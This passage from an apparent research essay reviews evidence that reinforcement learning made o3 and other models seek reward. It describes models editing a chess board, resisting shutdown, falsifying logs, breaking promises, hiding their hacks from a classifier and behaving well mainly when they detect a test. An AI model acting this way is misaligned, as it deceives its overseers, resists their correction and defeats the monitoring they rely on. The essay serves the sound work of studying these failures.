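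### Whether resisting shutdown is specification gaming

The chess hack fits the definition of specification gaming well. The stated measure is winning, and a model that edits the board wins without playing better chess. Shutdown resistance fits only loosely, because the model solves the maths problems honestly and removes an obstacle to finishing them. This could be called gaming if the measure is finishing all the problems and the user wanted a safe shutdown, but when the prompt explicitly asks for shutdown, disobedience is the simpler description. Uuk and colleagues treat resistance to shutdown as a separate property, self-preservation, although the evidence above gives little reason to think o3 was trying to preserve itself.

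What links the two tests is that o3 pursued the task past a limit that most people would have recognised.

### An outside replication

The June 2025 exercise that reran the chess match also tested the same five models on METR's and Palisade's other scenarios, mostly in simplified form. Each simplified scenario was a conversation in which the model gave a single response, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether that response was an attempt to cheat. Overall, o3 cheated the most, followed by o1-preview, and the three Claude models rarely cheated.

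o3's plan for METR's Optimize LLM Foundry task involved cheating in 98% of runs. On the kernel task it never cheated under the original prompt, whereas METR had seen it do so in about 20% of full runs. The researchers suspected that o3 turns to cheating there after honest attempts fail, which a single response leaves no room for.

o3's lead did not extend to the shutdown scenario, where o1-preview tried to prevent the shutdown in 61% of runs and o3 in 29%. But o3 rarely carried on as normal. Most often it gave a useless reply, such as a random number or an invented problem. The researchers found these replies hard to classify.

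They thought this scenario was unrealistic because the sums were trivial and the threat was sudden, so they wrote another in which the model had to factorise large numbers and nobody told it that any work remained. o3 tried to prevent the shutdown in 27% of runs when it saw the contents of the shutdown script early in the conversation, in 11% when it saw them late, and in none when it did not see them.

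## Whether reinforcement learning causes the behaviour

METR and Palisade both suspected that o3 learned its behaviour during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A simple version of this explanation is that o3 found exploits during training, the checking program rewarded them, and o3 kept using them in tests. A broader version is that training taught o3 to work out what its grader rewards and to aim for that, usually by doing the task but sometimes by cheating. The broader version could be true even if o3 hardly ever cheated in training.

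The 2025 tests could not establish either version because they covered only finished models. OpenAI had trained o3 in several stages, including safety training, and testing the finished model can't show which stage produced the cheating. Research from 2026 provides more direct evidence by comparing models at different points in their training.

### Models before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly released models. In three pairs, the second model is the first one after reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 came from V3 in this way, QwQ-32B from Qwen 2.5 32B, and Magistral 1.2 from Mistral Medium 3. The fourth pair, two versions of OLMo 3, differs slightly because the earlier version had already learned to copy other models' written reasoning.

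The researchers tested every pair in settings that offered a way to score well without doing what the user wanted. In two of the three coding settings, the model has three tries at a programming problem, but one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so only code that returns that wrong answer can pass them all. In the third, the model must fill in a file of answers, but one task description is missing, and the model games the check if it makes up an answer. The other five settings involve no coding. For example, a customer-service model can withhold the feedback link from angry customers, and a sales model can log an invalid sale to reach its quota.

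The later model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases ranging from 32% for OLMo to 170%. On average, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings, to about four times its earlier rate, and by 43% in the others. All these models had trained on maths and coding problems, so the larger rise in coding would be expected if the training were responsible.

Part of the rise may reflect greater ability. Some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, such as filling in the answer file, and a model has to be able to operate an environment to cheat in it. This problem is smaller in the two multiple-choice settings, where the model only has to pick the answer that will score best. The 43% figure therefore probably reflects a change in inclination better than the 301% figure does, although it also includes settings that require more than picking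 an answer.

The pairs also don't isolate reinforcement learning perfectly. R1's training, unlike R1-Zero's, included stages other than reinforcement learning. OLMo's increase could be small because the earlier version had already picked up some gaming from the R1 and QwQ-32B reasoning it copied. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the later models had practised exploits in training or had acquired a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find.

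A separate experiment varied how much six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reason before acting. All six gamed more at the high setting than at the low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning. Extra time to think of a cheat therefore explains little of the behaviour, and the effect of reasoning training seems to be present even when a model reasons briefly.

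Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes writes code that recognises particular test cases instead of solving the problem. Its developer, Anthropic, attributes this at least partly to reinforcement learning that rewarded the same behaviour. The simple explanation that reinforcement learning causes the behaviour therefore appears to be right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The evidence from o3's own training fits this explanation less well.

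### Inside o3's training run

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined checkpoints of o3, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. OpenAI saved these during reinforcement learning that aimed only to make the model more capable, before any safety training. Comparing them avoids several of the problems with the open pairs, because it follows a single model through one kind of training.

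The researchers were looking for metagaming, their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to fix a program is metagaming if it reasons about what hidden tests will run afterwards. Over this stretch of training, the share of alignment tests containing a remark by o3 that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such remarks stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming overall increased on both kinds of test. Explicit reasoning about reward also increased, and o3 searched its environment for a grader more often. One chain of thought included the words "we only care about grade for this conversation".

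Longer chains of thought can't fully explain the rise in metagaming. In the Log Falsification test, the model records readings that exceed a required threshold and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Metagaming rose steadily in this test while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

o3's actions changed less clearly than what it wrote. In one test, o3 filled in a survey about what powers it wanted, then had to give a copy to a safety board that could deny it those powers. It falsified the copy at a high rate from the start, and the rate fluctuated without a significant net change. In many of the other alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high. Thinking about the grader did not reliably make o3 behave better or worse.

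The most surprising result is that the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low in all the training environments. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that o3 cheats because its training often rewarded cheating. It doesn't rule that idea out, since METR's experience suggests that monitors miss cases, and a rare exploit has a large effect under the update rule if the model can't otherwise solve the task. But anyone who argues that training often rewarded cheating now also has to assume that frequent cheating went unnoticed.

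The broader version doesn't need that assumption. Working out what a hidden test will check helps a model pass it honestly, so training would strengthen the habit even if no attempt ever cheated. A model with that habit might then cheat when its scorer is as exposed as METR's. This account fits the checkpoints better, but evidence of metagaming alone can't confirm it, because a model may write about its grader and then ignore it.

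### Following a hint about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test of whether the o3 checkpoints acted on such thoughts. The user asked for one kind of number, while a stray field in the prompt implied that the other kind would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed this hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It didn't follow the hint when the field had a negative name such as "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever was prominent in the prompt. It also followed a hint written in brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, after decoding it entirely in its chain of thought.

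Warnings reduced this behaviour but did not end it. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint after the prompt explained that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning. In some of these cases, it reasoned its way to the conclusion that the threat of review was a bluff.

A hint in the prompt can fail to expose a reward-seeking model, because the model may treat the hint as a trick. If it predicts that the real grader is checking whether it uses the hint, it might ignore the hint and look obedient.

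### The grader gap

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) avoided this weakness by changing what the model believed before the test began. OpenAI collaborated on the study with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The study defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards, whether or not that involves cheating.

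The researchers instilled each belief by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated the belief as fact. One set described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. The documents also described users who prefer the longer alternative, a for-loop. Without that detail, the model might write more comprehensions because it had concluded that users like them too, rather than to please the grader. A second copy of the model learned the reverse, that the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.

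Both copies then did the same programming tasks. A shorter account by the same researchers, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is the feature (comprehensions), and $\text{rate}_f$ is the share of outputs that contain it. $G_f, D_{\neg f}$ means the grader prefers the feature and the other party prefers its opposite, and $G_{\neg f}, D_f$ means the reverse. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the grader gap is 30 percentage points. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero, however often it used comprehensions.

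Højmark and colleagues applied this to four o3 checkpoints, all from before safety training. Using three features of coding style, they set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, and also set those three against one another. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three comparisons. The gaps among the other three stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so o3 was not simply becoming more responsive to authority. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but much less certain on longer programming exercises.

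Choices about quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers also tested one that matters, whether to keep a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
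| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader's preference in both, which made it mostly honest when the grader wanted honesty (right-hand column). It broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as it did in the 87% condition, so almost all of the change came from the belief that the grader wanted honesty. In Log Falsification, the gap between conditions was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

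Because nobody knows in advance what o3 is pursuing, the researchers first checked their measure on three models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks it identified the right party every time, but on the three other tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers then used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by RLVR on coding tasks with editable tests. Both had learned to cheat by changing the tests. In the stronger of the two, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In a version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

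It is somewhat circular to use the Redwood models both to validate the measure and to show that learning to cheat makes a model more reward-seeking. But the documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why these models changed their coding style to suit a fictional grader.

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning made o3 more attentive to its grader, and that this attention affected what it did. It also gives some support to the suspicion, raised by a commenter on Palisade's shutdown test, that reasoning models act as if a hidden grader will score them at the end. However, the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the extra training on documents could have changed the model in ways the researchers didn't intend. It also doesn't show how much of o3's cheating in METR's tests came from reward-seeking,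 because METR tested later versions of the model.

### Models that developers trained to cheat

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers reported on a model that they had deliberately rewarded for cheating, using reinforcement learning in environments with exploitable rewards. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*. Before this training, the model answered 0.7% of harmful requests that it had learned to refuse. Afterwards, it answered 29% of them when a visible grader rewarded answering. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse, then gave priority to the grader.

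In some of its reasoning, the model also weighed the gain from an exploit against the probability that a monitor would catch it. When it learned that a classifier would review its transcripts, its rate of concealed hacking rose from 4% to 19%. On a broad automated audit, however, it seemed as aligned as it had been before the training. Its misbehaviour had spread well beyond the original exploits but appeared only where a grader or a reward was prominent, so an audit that didn't mention grading could miss it.

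An earlier Anthropic study, from November 2025, found that the harm extended beyond reward hacking. According to its abstract, which thezvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers gave a model knowledge of reward hacking strategies and then trained it in real coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack, and it also began to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about malicious goals and attempt sabotage.

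Reinforcement learning was only one factor there, since the model first learned about hacking from documents or prompts. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports, as its title indicates, that reinforcement learning alone can produce reward hacking without the broader misalignment.

The o3 checkpoints look more like the model from August 2026. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the evaluations from the November 2025 study on them and found no misaligned behaviour, and in their other tests they never saw o3 adopt a malicious persona. o3 took many misaligned actions, but its chain of thought usually contained no clear reason for them, so it is hard to say whether o3 pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The distinction may not matter much for the cheating METR saw, but it would matter a great deal in a model capable of pursuing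 a long-term plan.

### Whether safety training removes the disposition or masks it

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, and the results varied widely between tests. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, where the model may falsely claim to have fixed a program, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a third test, o3 was told that a high score would lead to restrictions on its abilities, which gave it a reason to underperform. Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% on that test, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

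o3 may have improved in Log Falsification because it learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or because it learned to stop writing about the grader while still taking it into account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. Commenters on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also disagreed. One thought the released o3 had mostly stopped following reward hints for the right reasons, because OpenAI was unlikely to have trained it on anything so similar. Another replied that o3 had partly learned to recognise traps, and that it still cheated after release. METR's examples confirm that the released model still cheated, so safety training can't have removed the disposition completely.

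OpenAI and Apollo later trained o3 specifically not to act covertly, and the results are direct evidence of some masking. Baum and colleagues report that covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 tests, while remarks about being in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The experimenters also found that o3 was less likely to act covertly when it was aware of being tested. Better recognition of tests may therefore explain some of the improvement, though a rise of about two percentage points in such remarks seems too small to explain all of it.

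Baum and colleagues argue that this ambiguity is built into the training. Training penalises neither a model that always follows a rule nor one that follows it only when a violation would be noticed. If breaking the rule unnoticed is sometimes the only way to finish a task, the second model earns more reward. This argument concerns what training favours and doesn't establish that any particular model has learned to comply conditionally. The researchers also note that a bias towards simpler solutions could favour the model that always complies, since it doesn't need to estimate whether anyone is watching.

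Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives for an agent that earns reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. To use invented numbers, if finishing earns 1, a caught violation carries a penalty of 2 and the monitor catches one violation in five, then an agent that can't finish within the rules earns 0.6 on average by breaking them and nothing by following them. Separate safety training may not correct this, because an agent that can tell it apart from task training can learn to follow the rules only during safety training.
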